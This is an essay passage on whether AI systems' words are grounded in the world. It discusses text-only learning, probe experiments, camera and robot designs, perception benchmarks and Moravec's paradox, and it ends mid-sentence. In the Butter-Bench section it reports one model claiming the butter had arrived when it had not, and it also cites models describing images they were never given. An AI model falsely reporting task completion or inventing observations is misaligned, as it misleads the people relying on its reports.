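6. Does "means something" require the machine only to have states about the thing, or also to recognise it, or to have some experience of it?

People most often go wrong on the second question by finding that one kind of grounding is present or absent and drawing a conclusion about all of them. Companies that sell chatbots often call an answer "grounded" when the model drew it from the customer's documents. This is epistemic grounding, and it doesn't show whether the model could recognise anything the documents describe. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they point out that a machine has never seen or touched anything and conclude that its "7" means nothing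 to it. The lack of senses matters a great deal for "horse", but it would count against "7" only if numbers needed grounding in perception. Enthusiasts can make the same kind of mistake after the camera is connected. If the machine looks at a table and correctly reports seven apples, that is some evidence that it can recognise and count apples, but it doesn't clarify what "7" meant in the proofs the machine wrote earlier.

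## What can be learned about the world from text alone

Suppose the machine's owners connect a camera to it, and the machine then describes a cup correctly. The description may come partly from the camera and partly from the many sentences about cups the machine had already read. To know what the camera added, a judge has to know how much text alone can convey about the world.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

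*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent usually concerns something outside language.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself, and three things happen:

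- A makes small talk. O copes, because the conversation only has to hang together.
- A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he sends praise that B has used before. A accepts it, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
- A bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to send.

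Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The obvious reply is that later language models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not be enough, because people constantly find new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This assumes that O can only memorise, but a system that had learned how sticks, rope and bears relate to one another could answer new questions. O's text is also unusually poor. Two people who both know what a coconut is rarely explain it, whereas a language model's training text includes encyclopedias and survival manuals, written for readers who have never seen the thing described.

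Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Companies also train current chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and often on images, so good advice from a chatbot does not clearly refute the claim.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against the claim. Bender and Koller consider a translation program that learns from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, this might show, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That view is possible, but it fits badly with the bear example. If O's failure to help A shows that O doesn't understand meaning, then success at equally demanding tasks should be some evidence of understanding.

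Those who doubt that text alone is enough also point out that children don't learn language by passively listening. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television. Since television has pictures as well as words, these findings suggest that children need interaction with people. They provide little evidence about whether a very different learner could manage with text.

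Their most useful example for the mathematical machine concerns the programming language Java. Imagine training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without ever running any of it, and then asking the model what a program will output. Bender and Koller consider the test unfair, and say that this is their point, because the code doesn't include what happens when it runs. Colleagues objected that real code contains unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input:

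```
assertEquals(4, add(2, 2));
```

Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such lines if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. The concession is important because in programming and arithmetic, much of what the symbols are about can itself appear in the text, unlike a physical object such as a coconut. The line above, for example, contains both the sum and its answer.

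### How a probe works

Researchers have since looked inside networks to see what they learn from text. Their main tool is the probe, a small separate model that a researcher trains to read one kind of fact from a network's internal numbers. To probe for colour, the researcher would:

1. Give the network sentences containing a colour word, and record the vector *h* that it computes for the word.
2. Pair each vector with a fact the network never received, such as the colour's position *y* in a space based on human vision.
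3. Use some of the pairs to fit a simple formula that predicts the position from the vector.
4. Test the formula on the pairs left out.

In the simplest case the formula is linear, and *W* and *b* are the numbers that the researcher fits:

$$\hat{y}=Wh+b$$

Good predictions for the left-out colours suggest that the vectors contain information about how colours look, but some of the success may come from what the probe itself has learned. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the probe has 1,000 weights to adjust for each prediction, enough to fit 18 colours perfectly even if the vectors were random. Testing on left-out pairs catches much of this overfitting, but not always all of it.

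A control task gives a further check. The researcher shuffles the positions, so that "red" might get the position of olive and "olive" that of pink, and trains the same kind of probe again. Any success on the shuffled task must come from the probe, because nothing in the vectors could match a random assignment. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=R^2_{\text{real}}-R^2_{\text{shuffled}}$$

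Here *R*² is the share of the variation in position that the probe predicts. A probe that scores 0.80 on the real task and 0.05 on the shuffled one has a selectivity of 0.75. If it scored 0.70 on the shuffled task, its selectivity would be only 0.10, and most of its apparent success would come from the probe's own training.

Even high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to edit the vectors, as McCoy and colleagues did.

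### Colour and direction

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained only on text with human colour vision. It used an existing survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips, and CIELAB, a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. The models, which included BERT, dated from 2019 and 2020.

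One test checked whether a model's vectors for the 18 most common colour words reflect how similar the colours look. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, so the vector for "orange" should be closer to the vector for "red". On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement reached 0.26 for BERT at the network's best-matching layer. This means the model matched human vision in about 63% of such comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no reliable agreement remained. The text had therefore conveyed a little about how colours look.

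The other test used a linear probe, whose selectivity was around 0.75 for BERT. This is weaker evidence, despite the much higher score, because the probe's input included information about colour that didn't come from text. The probe had to predict each chip's position from an average of the vectors for the words people had used for that chip, weighted by how many people had used each word. If 30 people called a chip blue and 21 called it green, the average lay between the two vectors. Those proportions came from people who could see the chip, and they reveal a lot about its colour. The probe should therefore do fairly well even if the vectors for "blue" and "green" were arbitrary. The control task doesn't expose this problem, because shuffling the chips' positions removes this information along with any that came from text. This may be why plain counts of which words occur next to each colour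 word scored 0.72, almost as high as BERT.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested, without a probe, whether a text-only model could work out a whole set of words after seeing what a few of them stood for. In one task, the model read small grids of zeros with a single 1. If the 1 was at the top right, the answer was "northeast". They gave the model examples for some directions, such as north and east, and then tested it on others, such as south and west.

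The model might have remembered similar grids from the internet, so they also rotated the worlds. Someone lost in the woods who is told that east is north will conclude that west is south. The conclusion is wrong, but it follows from knowing how the directions relate. A model that has learned the relations should do equally well in a rotated world, but badly in a scrambled one, where each word stands for a random direction. The largest model, GPT-3, did just that on words missing from its examples:

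| Words tested | Original world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (left, top) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours, given as numeric codes | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

These scores are low, even with lenient marking that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But the pattern across the columns is still good evidence that GPT-3 had learned relations between the words. Four smaller models did no better than guessing on directions.

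Rotating the directions hardly affected GPT-3's accuracy, which also suggests a limit on what it had learned, since it relied on the examples to establish which way was north. Patel and Pavlick interpret this optimistically, suggesting that a model could learn a domain's structure from text and then need only a few examples to connect that structure to the world.

### Boards, places and dates

The best evidence that a network uses such a structure comes from the Othello network that Coelho Mollo and Millière cited. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show what is on each square. Probes could still recover the board from the network's internal vectors. The researchers then edited the vectors to represent a different board, and the network's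 predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. Later that year Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the board if it was trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of "black" or "white".

Othello suits this sort of learning because the board determines which moves are legal. Language is less constrained by the world it describes, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) lists places and dates among the things that probes have recovered from language models. In the best-known example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the model's vector for its name.

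Much of this result could arise without the model containing a map. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) notes evidence that word co-occurrence alone can reproduce some properties of geographical maps. So text contains information about where places are, but a probe can't show whether a model can use that information to plan a route.

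### What text conveys badly

Colours, boards and maps are easy cases because a few numbers can describe them. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of knowledge. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the instructions given to people in earlier surveys. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

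Each comparison tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another on a given scale. There was no evidence of this in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the general scales, compared with only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions.

Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had also trained on images. The two that had trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, reached human levels of agreement in 6 of 14 general comparisons and in none of the 22 about senses or actions. The gap was large on some scales. GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad words are correlated with people's at over 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, but its ratings for actions with the feet and legs correlated at only 0.38, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reported in a preprint of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*

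It is less certain that the models did worse on actions than on the senses. When Xu and colleagues compared how whole sets of ratings arranged the words, this was true of OpenAI's models but not Google's. They suggest that people may describe movements less often than sensations, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. More text could fix the problem for the mathematical machine if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

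People blind from birth are a useful comparison because they can learn a lot about colour without seeing it. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott reviews studies in which blind and sighted people's judgements of which colours are alike often correlate well. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, both groups agreed that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two pairs of trousers. Blind participants were less sure of particular colours, and some gave a sensible explanation for a wrong one, saying that polar bears are black to absorb heat. But as Harnad pointed out, blind people have other grounded words to build on.

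The models in Xu and colleagues' study are now old. In 2026, Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on a similar rating task with 751 nouns and 14 scales. The best model's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.76, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for people. Larger models did better. These results suggest the gap in ratings is closing, but a model can have a high average over 14 scales and still do poorly on one of them, and the scales weren't the same as in the earlier study.

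A different task produced a much larger gap. The researchers gave models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. People often mention feelings and inner states, but the models did so less often and gave more words that are merely associated with the noun. The correlation between the models' answers and people's never exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models' answers were also more similar to one another than to people's.

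Chlapanis and colleagues call this a grounding gap. They conclude that the models can produce the relevant knowledge when asked directly but don't draw on it as people do when answering freely. The finding seems solid, because a second experiment with different words gave nearly the same result. The name is more questionable, because companies train chatbots to answer in a certain style, and a shared style could make models resemble one another and leave out feelings, whatever their concepts are like. Leading models of 2026 were also generally trained on images as well as text, so the study can't show what text alone provides.

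A more basic problem with using ratings as evidence about grounding is that a model can be trained to match them. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on human ratings of sensory and bodily experience. On words kept for testing, the match between its arrangement of concepts and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. Training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

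This model could not smell or grasp anything, but it learned from numbers what people say about smelling and grasping. A good match with human ratings is therefore poor evidence that a system has sensory experience. Because the right text might have been enough, a bad match is equally poor evidence that the system needs such experience. Xu and colleagues measured how much of this knowledge models had picked up from ordinary training, which is still useful to know before adding sensors.

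### Why matching structure doesn't fix reference

Even a perfect match between a model's colour words and human vision would not show that its "red" refers to red, as a small example illustrates.

Place six colours evenly around a circle, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. Suppose that a text describes only which colours are neighbours and which are opposites. Now turn the circle by a third, so that each word stands for the colour two places further on:

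| Word | Usual meaning | Meaning after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | green |
| yellow | yellow | cyan |
| green | green | blue |
| cyan | cyan | magenta |
| blue | blue | red |
| magenta | magenta | yellow |

Every sentence in the text stays true. For example, "Yellow is between red and green" now means that cyan is between green and blue, and "Red is opposite cyan" now means that green is opposite magenta. The circle has six positions and can be read in either direction, so 12 assignments fit the text equally well. A reader with only the text could not pick out the right one.

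Two examples from outside the text would be enough to match the color words to colors. If someone shows the reader what "red" stands for, two assignments remain: the usual one and its mirror image, in which yellow swaps with magenta and green with blue. Showing what "yellow" stands for leaves only the usual one. Showing "cyan" instead would not help, because cyan is opposite red in both assignments. The Othello network has a similar limit, because every legal game is still legal if someone rotates the board 180 degrees and renames the squares to match.

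Real colours are less symmetrical than this. Yellow is lighter than blue, for instance, and blood isn't blue. With enough facts like these, only one way of matching colour words to colours might remain. But this assumes that the words are about colours, and that "lighter" and "blood" keep their usual meanings. Putnam argued that one can swap the things in the world in any way and reinterpret every word to compensate, so that all the same sentences are still true. Adding more text doesn't solve this, because the new words can be reinterpreted too. Some philosophers, notably David Lewis, reply that such reinterpretations are too contrived to be what anyone means. This is plausible, but it appeals to something beyond the pattern of the text.

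In another reply, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's inputs are more than strings because they have a history of people using them to refer to things. Rhee describes this view and a stronger version by Steffen Koch, in which a model's use of a name inherits its reference through a chain of earlier uses. On either view, the turned circle is the wrong interpretation even though it fits every sentence, because the people who wrote the text used "red" for red things, not green ones.

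This does solve the problem of the circle. It also implies that the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, because A and B used it for coconuts, even though the octopus couldn't identify one on a beach. But on this view, reference requires very little. A photocopy of A's instructions also contains a word that refers to coconuts, and nobody thinks the paper understands it. Rhee similarly objects that a history of use doesn't explain what inside the model lets the inherited reference guide its behaviour.

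Probing experiments show that a language model, unlike a photocopy, has an internal state that places red nearer to orange than to blue. Because this state has the right place in the structure of colors and the model acquired it from people who used the word "red" for red things, it is a better candidate for being about red than something with only the structure or only the history. Coelho Mollo and Millière would also require that training selected the state for carrying information about red.

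The judge can apply this to the mathematical machine before anyone connects the camera. The judge tells the machine in text that six lamps stand in a ring at 40°, 100°, 160° and so on, in the order of the colours above, and that the lamp at 40° is red and the one at 100° is yellow. The judge then asks for the colour of the lamp at 160°. If the machine answers "green", it can extend two examples to the rest of the ring using only what it has read. If the judge instead waited until the camera was running and taught it "red" and "yellow" by showing it two lamps, its success with the other four might look like something it had learned by seeing.

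## What sensors and a body add

A camera can add different things to a machine, depending on how engineers connect it. People say a machine is "connected to sensors" when a separate program describes the scene to it, when engineers have trained it on pictures and text together, or when it steers a robot using its own cameras. Each of these arrangements ties the word "cup" to the cup on the table in a different way.

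### Three designs

The cheapest design leaves the reasoner as it was and adds a captioning program:

1. The camera takes a picture of the table.
2. The captioning program turns the picture into a sentence, such as "A white cup stands on a wooden table."
3. The harness adds this sentence to the reasoner's prompt.
4. The reasoner answers in text.

The reasoner still reads only text, though the text now describes this particular table, much as a friend might describe a room over the phone. If the captioner leaves out a crack in the cup, the reasoner can't inspect the cup, although some versions let it query the captioner. If the captioner mistakes a bowl for a cup, the reasoner can detect the error only if a later description conflicts with that one. Someone who accepts the systems reply to Searle might credit the whole machine with a connection to the cup, but the part that proved the theorems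 still depends on testimony.

The second design puts pictures and words into the same vector space:

1. Software cuts the picture into small squares. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns each square into a vector.
3. Another layer converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for its tokens.
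4. The model receives the picture and the question as one sequence, and predicts the words of the answer:

$$\underbrace{v_1,\;v_2,\;\dots,\;v_{576}}_{\text{the picture}},\;\underbrace{w_1,\;w_2,\;\dots,\;w_n}_{\text{“What is on the table?”}}$$

Engineers train the system on a huge number of pictures paired with text. When it predicts "bowl" and the text has "cup", the learning algorithm adjusts the weights. The model develops something like the learned detectors in Harnad's scheme, which link the word "cup" to how cups look in a way the model itself can use. But the correction comes from the training data, and the weights usually stay fixed after training. The trained model can detect a mistake about a particular cup only if it can take another picture. The design also doesn't force it to use the picture when the question alone suggests an answer.

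A vision-language-action model goes further by turning pictures and instructions into commands for a robot. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts one of Google DeepMind's models to a humanoid robot, describes the loop:

1. The model receives two pictures from cameras in the robot's head, along with the positions of its upper-body joints, the tilt of its torso and its height.
2. It outputs a plan for the next 1.6 seconds, with target angles for the arms and hands and a speed and heading for the legs.
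3. A separate controller turns the plan into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.
4. When the 1.6 seconds are over, the model takes in new pictures and plans again.

If the hand closes beside the cup, the next pictures show the cup still on the table, and the next plan can be different. The system thus both uses and corrects its connection to the world. The correction is a little slow, because if someone moves the cup 0.2 seconds into a plan, the model can't respond for another 1.4 seconds. It also corrects the robot's movement but not its understanding of the word, so a robot that has learned to treat bowls as cups will keep fetching bowls until someone retrains it.

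The owners of a mathematical machine would probably combine these designs. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that watches video, talks to people and plans the steps of a task, then hands each movement to a vision-language-action model. To supervise well, the reasoning model has to estimate how far a task has progressed. When it sorted video frames into five levels of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was much more accurate, at 91.3%, in finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its word "finished" is therefore loosely tied to events it can check.

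In a machine of this kind, the network that proves theorems may be separate from the one that moves the arm. If so, picking up a cup neatly is evidence about the arm network, but very little evidence about what "cup" means in the theorem-proving network.

### Telling perception from guessing

A model that can process pictures may still answer from patterns it learned from text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They reported car number plates and diagnosed melanomas.

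Asadi and colleagues then gave four leading models six standard tests of visual understanding, with the pictures and without them, and calculated what they call a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the pictures}}{\text{accuracy with the pictures}}$$

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images, and the medical tests were the easiest to answer that way. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, so a high score on that test is not evidence that a system can read an X-ray.

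A model's score without pictures also depends on what testers tell it. GPT-5.1 did worse when researchers told it there was no picture and asked it to guess than when they let it assume there was one. Testers who ask a model to guess will therefore underestimate how well it can answer without pictures.

A high mirage score doesn't show that the model ignores pictures when it has them. If the wording gives the answer away, a model that looks carefully and a model that never looks will both get the question right. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, devised a finer test for questions that come with several pictures. They turned some or all of the pictures gray, without changing their number, order or size, and worked out how much of the benefit of seeing everything a model could get from a single picture:

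$$\rho=\frac{\text{accuracy with one picture}-\text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with all}-\text{accuracy with none}}$$

Across 23 models, the median was 0.78 on questions that an audit had found answerable from one picture or from the text alone, and 0.18 on questions that needed more than one picture. With pictures from other questions in place of gray ones, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14. This was a useful check because a gray square is an unusual input and might itself have disrupted the models' answers.

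On questions that needed several pictures, 75–85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer that the same model gave when it was shown only one of the pictures. Random wrong answers would have matched about half the time. These models were using a picture but failing to combine it with the others.

The judge can test the mathematical machine by using the same questions four times. The numbers below are invented. The judge has 200 photographs of tabletops, each with a four-choice question such as "What colour is the banana?"

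| What the machine receives | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The original photograph | 160 |
| A gray rectangle of the same size | 110 |
| An unrelated photograph, marked by the original answers | 104 |
| The original with one object altered, marked by the new answers | 96 |

The original score is 80%, but the mirage score is 110 ÷ 160, or about 0.69. Unrelated photographs gave nearly the same result as gray rectangles, so the grayness probably didn't lower the score. The right photographs added only 50 correct answers, or 25% of the questions.

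That 25% may be too low, because it excludes questions like the banana's colour, which a machine that can't see would also answer with "yellow". To correct for this, the judge alters the object in each question, for example by making the banana blue. The judge then checks that people can see the change and counts the questions that the machine gets right in both versions. Suppose there are 84, or 42%. Apart from a few lucky guesses, the machine's answers to these questions changed with the object. On the other 76 questions that it got right at first, it was wrong after the change. If it usually repeated its old answer, it was relying on habit or hadn't looked closely enough.

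The same procedure works for a microphone. The judge can replace a recording with silence, substitute another recording, or change one word in it.

### Things that people find easy to see

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,876 short-answer questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. To prevent guessing, they rejected any question that a model could answer from the text alone. They also required three ordinary people to answer each question correctly. In November 2026 they reported results for eight models, of which GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%.

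Even this score overstates Astra's accuracy on a single attempt, because Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any one of three attempts was right. Its single-attempt accuracy lies between this score and 21.9%, the figure if it got each solved question right only once. Astra did well at telling similar things apart (83.4%) and badly at counting (27.5%), though no other model did better at counting.

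The same model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. *BabyVision* (2026), a test that compares models with children aged 3 to 12, describes earlier models that also excelled at expert tasks but struggled with basic perception.

The size of the gap in HumanSightBench partly reflects how Su and colleagues chose the questions. After checking the questions with people, they removed those that models already answered reliably. The remaining questions are easy for people and hard for models, so the scores don't measure what share of ordinary seeing the models have mastered. The study also left out Claude and Gemini. And the gap is shrinking, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 10.7% on the counting questions.

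Cho and colleagues found a similar limit on questions with several pictures. They chose 400 questions that were hard for open models, and the best commercial model scored 68% on them.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, until those skills feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to overtake them.

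The paradox is a fair description of some present gaps, but a poor rule for predicting which task machines will master next. A model that can do research mathematics but can't count objects in a picture fits it well. People notice such contrasts because they are surprising, and tests like HumanSightBench select for them. Nobody has a name for tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as reading a clearly printed sign. The history doesn't fit the paradox neatly either, because software was good at recognising objects in photographs years before it could prove an important new theorem.

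A rival to the evolutionary explanation is that machines learn whatever they have plenty of data about. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, and a program can check new proofs, but nobody has written down how to tie a bin bag in anything like the detail a robot needs. *TAO-DA* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, used 9,080 demonstrations that researchers recorded by steering the robot, whereas language models train on trillions of tokens. If data is the main problem, performance on a physical task should rise quickly once someone collects enough examples of it.

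### Brooks's case for starting with the body

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. Brooks's hypothesis holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, so engineers should start with simple machines that sense and act, and add more complex behaviour only when the simple behaviour works. Traditional AI researchers had worked on sophisticated reasoning in very simple domains, hoping that their methods would carry over to the real world. Brooks preferred to start with simple tasks done reliably in a messy world and hoped to work up to more sophisticated ones.

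Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", and his robot Herbert, which collected drink cans from desks, shows what he meant. One part of Herbert found a can and drove the robot up to it. This part sent no message to the arm, which began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert carried it away as if it had found the can itself. Herbert needed no internal map of the desk, because it could sense the desk directly.

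Unlike Herbert, the mathematical machine has no body, and its theorems are strong evidence that engineers don't need to build one before they can get sophisticated reasoning. Brooks could answer that reasoning was never the hard part, and that reasoning developed apart from the world will not carry over to it. The robot experiments test that answer.

### A robot that fetches butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as the high-level controllers of a household robot. The researchers, from the company Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, so that a model could drive it with simple commands, without a separate vision-language-action model. The robot could take photographs, look at a map, drive, turn and send messages. Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building's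 layout in advance also operated the robot through a web page, using the same tools.

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
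| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for people. The human operators had no better camera or wheels than the models, so the equipment doesn't explain the difference, but they had a lifetime's experience of rooms, doors and other people.

The failures were often basic. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to get a better view of a bag, lost track of where it was, and gave up. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and drove off to its dock six seconds later. Models sent the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. One model recognised some stairs and drove closer to photograph them as a warning, but misjudged the distance and went over the edge. Even the 60% for route planning probably overstates the models' ability. They kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and Sharrock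 and colleagues thought the successes came from the robot happening to drift round a corner.

This is good evidence for Brooks's worry, since models that were excellent at analytical problems did badly with a simple body. Training for physical reasoning didn't clearly help. A version of Gemini with that training averaged only 27%, although it may have been built on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

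Gemini's 40% means 12 successes in 30 attempts and Claude's 37% means 11, so the ranking of the leading models could easily change if the test were repeated. More importantly, all the models date from 2025, so the 40% doesn't measure the systems that now prove famous theorems. Those systems may do much better, but Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published a later round.

### Arms and hands

Most of the results for robot arms and hands from the second half of 2026 come from the companies that make the robots. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that in tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid picked objects up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in just 36% of the time. It closed a bin bag in 44% of attempts. These tests had no human comparison,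 but most adults would expect to do nearly all of these tasks every time.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. At two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The head of the company that built the robot said the models had improved greatly after a few weeks of extra training. That favours a lack of training data over evolution as the explanation of Moravec's paradox, at least for a single repetitive task.

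A 96% success rate doesn't show that the gap has closed in general, since it still means about one failure in 25 attempts. A DeepMind director expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks. On more than 200 laboratory tasks, DeepMind reported success rates 30–100% higher than before. This is a relative gain, so a task with a 36% success rate would reach 72% at best.

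Robots score lower on harder tests of dexterity. In *Beyond Actions* (2026), the best method succeeded in 841 of 1,650 attempts across eleven tasks, or 51%. It succeeded 29% of the time on a task based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with rings and pegs. A beginner can write a program that lists the correct moves, but the robot also has to carry them out with two hands. The method did worst at unlocking an iPad, with a 7% success rate.

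If the cup is always in the same place during training, a robot can also succeed by repeating a learned movement and barely using its camera. Testers can expose this by moving objects, the equivalent of altering an object in a photograph. *Z-sight* (2026) reports that models trained only to output actions got much worse when the target's position varied. In another of its comparisons, Xiaomi Robotics-0 succeeded 62.9% of the time in tidy scenes and 18.2% in randomised ones. A judge who watches the mathematical machine pick up a cup should therefore move the cup and ask for it again.

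The same study gives some evidence against Brooks's slogan. Its model, Z-sight, learns to predict future spatial information as well as actions, and it performed better when targets moved. The best method in *Beyond Actions* also predicts where the robot will need to act next. Both results suggest that a robot benefits from an internal model of what will happen next, even when it can check the world directly. Current practice also goes against Brooks's order of construction, because engineers usually build robot models from networks already trained on text and pictures. But his emphasis on testing machines in a messy world still looks right, since a score from a tidy scene can be more than three times too high.

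### Whether sight improves reasoning

Sensors might also make the machine better at problems that have nothing to do with seeing. Visual imagery sometimes helps people with mathematics, and Chalmers asked whether pictures do the same for language models. OpenAI had tested a text-only version of GPT-4 and one that also handled pictures. The two usually got equal or very close scores on standardised tests such as law school exams, though the version with pictures was sometimes slightly ahead. Chalmers suggested that it might have been ahead simply because its training pictures contained useful information missing from the text.

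GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its results may not hold for models trained on far more pictures and video. The comparison is also harder to repeat now, because leading models usually learn from pictures as well as text. A fair test would require training the same model twice, once with pictures and once without.

If the owners of the mathematical machine only plug a camera into the finished system, its weights stay the same, and so does its ability to solve problems given purely in text. If they retrain it on pictures and its mathematics improves, the cause could be the captions that usually come with pictures, which are more text. To check, they could train another copy on the captions alone. If that copy improves just as much, the pictures didn't cause the improvement.

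## Mathematical skill as a sign of general ability in people

Regardless of what the cameras add, the machine's owners may argue that anything able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be able to handle most other problems too. People reason this way about one another, as when a teacher hears that a new pupil is brilliant at mathematics and expects decent essays as well. The teacher is usually right. Psychologists have measured how reliable this expectation is, and some of their evidence also bears on why it works, which a judge needs to know before applying the same reasoning to a machine.

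### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics*, combined 680 studies with more than 370,000 participants. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge, and they counted only nonverbal tests of it, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Its average correlation was 0.41 with mathematics and 0.38 with reading. Singer and Strasser (2017), in *The Association Between Arithmetic and Reading Performance in School*, found an average correlation of 0.55 between arithmetic and reading among 58,923 pupils. Together these figures fill a small correlation matrix, if arithmetic can stand in for mathematics:

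| | Nonverbal reasoning | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Reading | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1 |

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, lies behind such correlations. Suppose that each test score is a mixture of *g* and something specific to that test, and that the specific parts are unrelated to one another. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. That gives three equations with three unknowns. For mathematics, the solution is:

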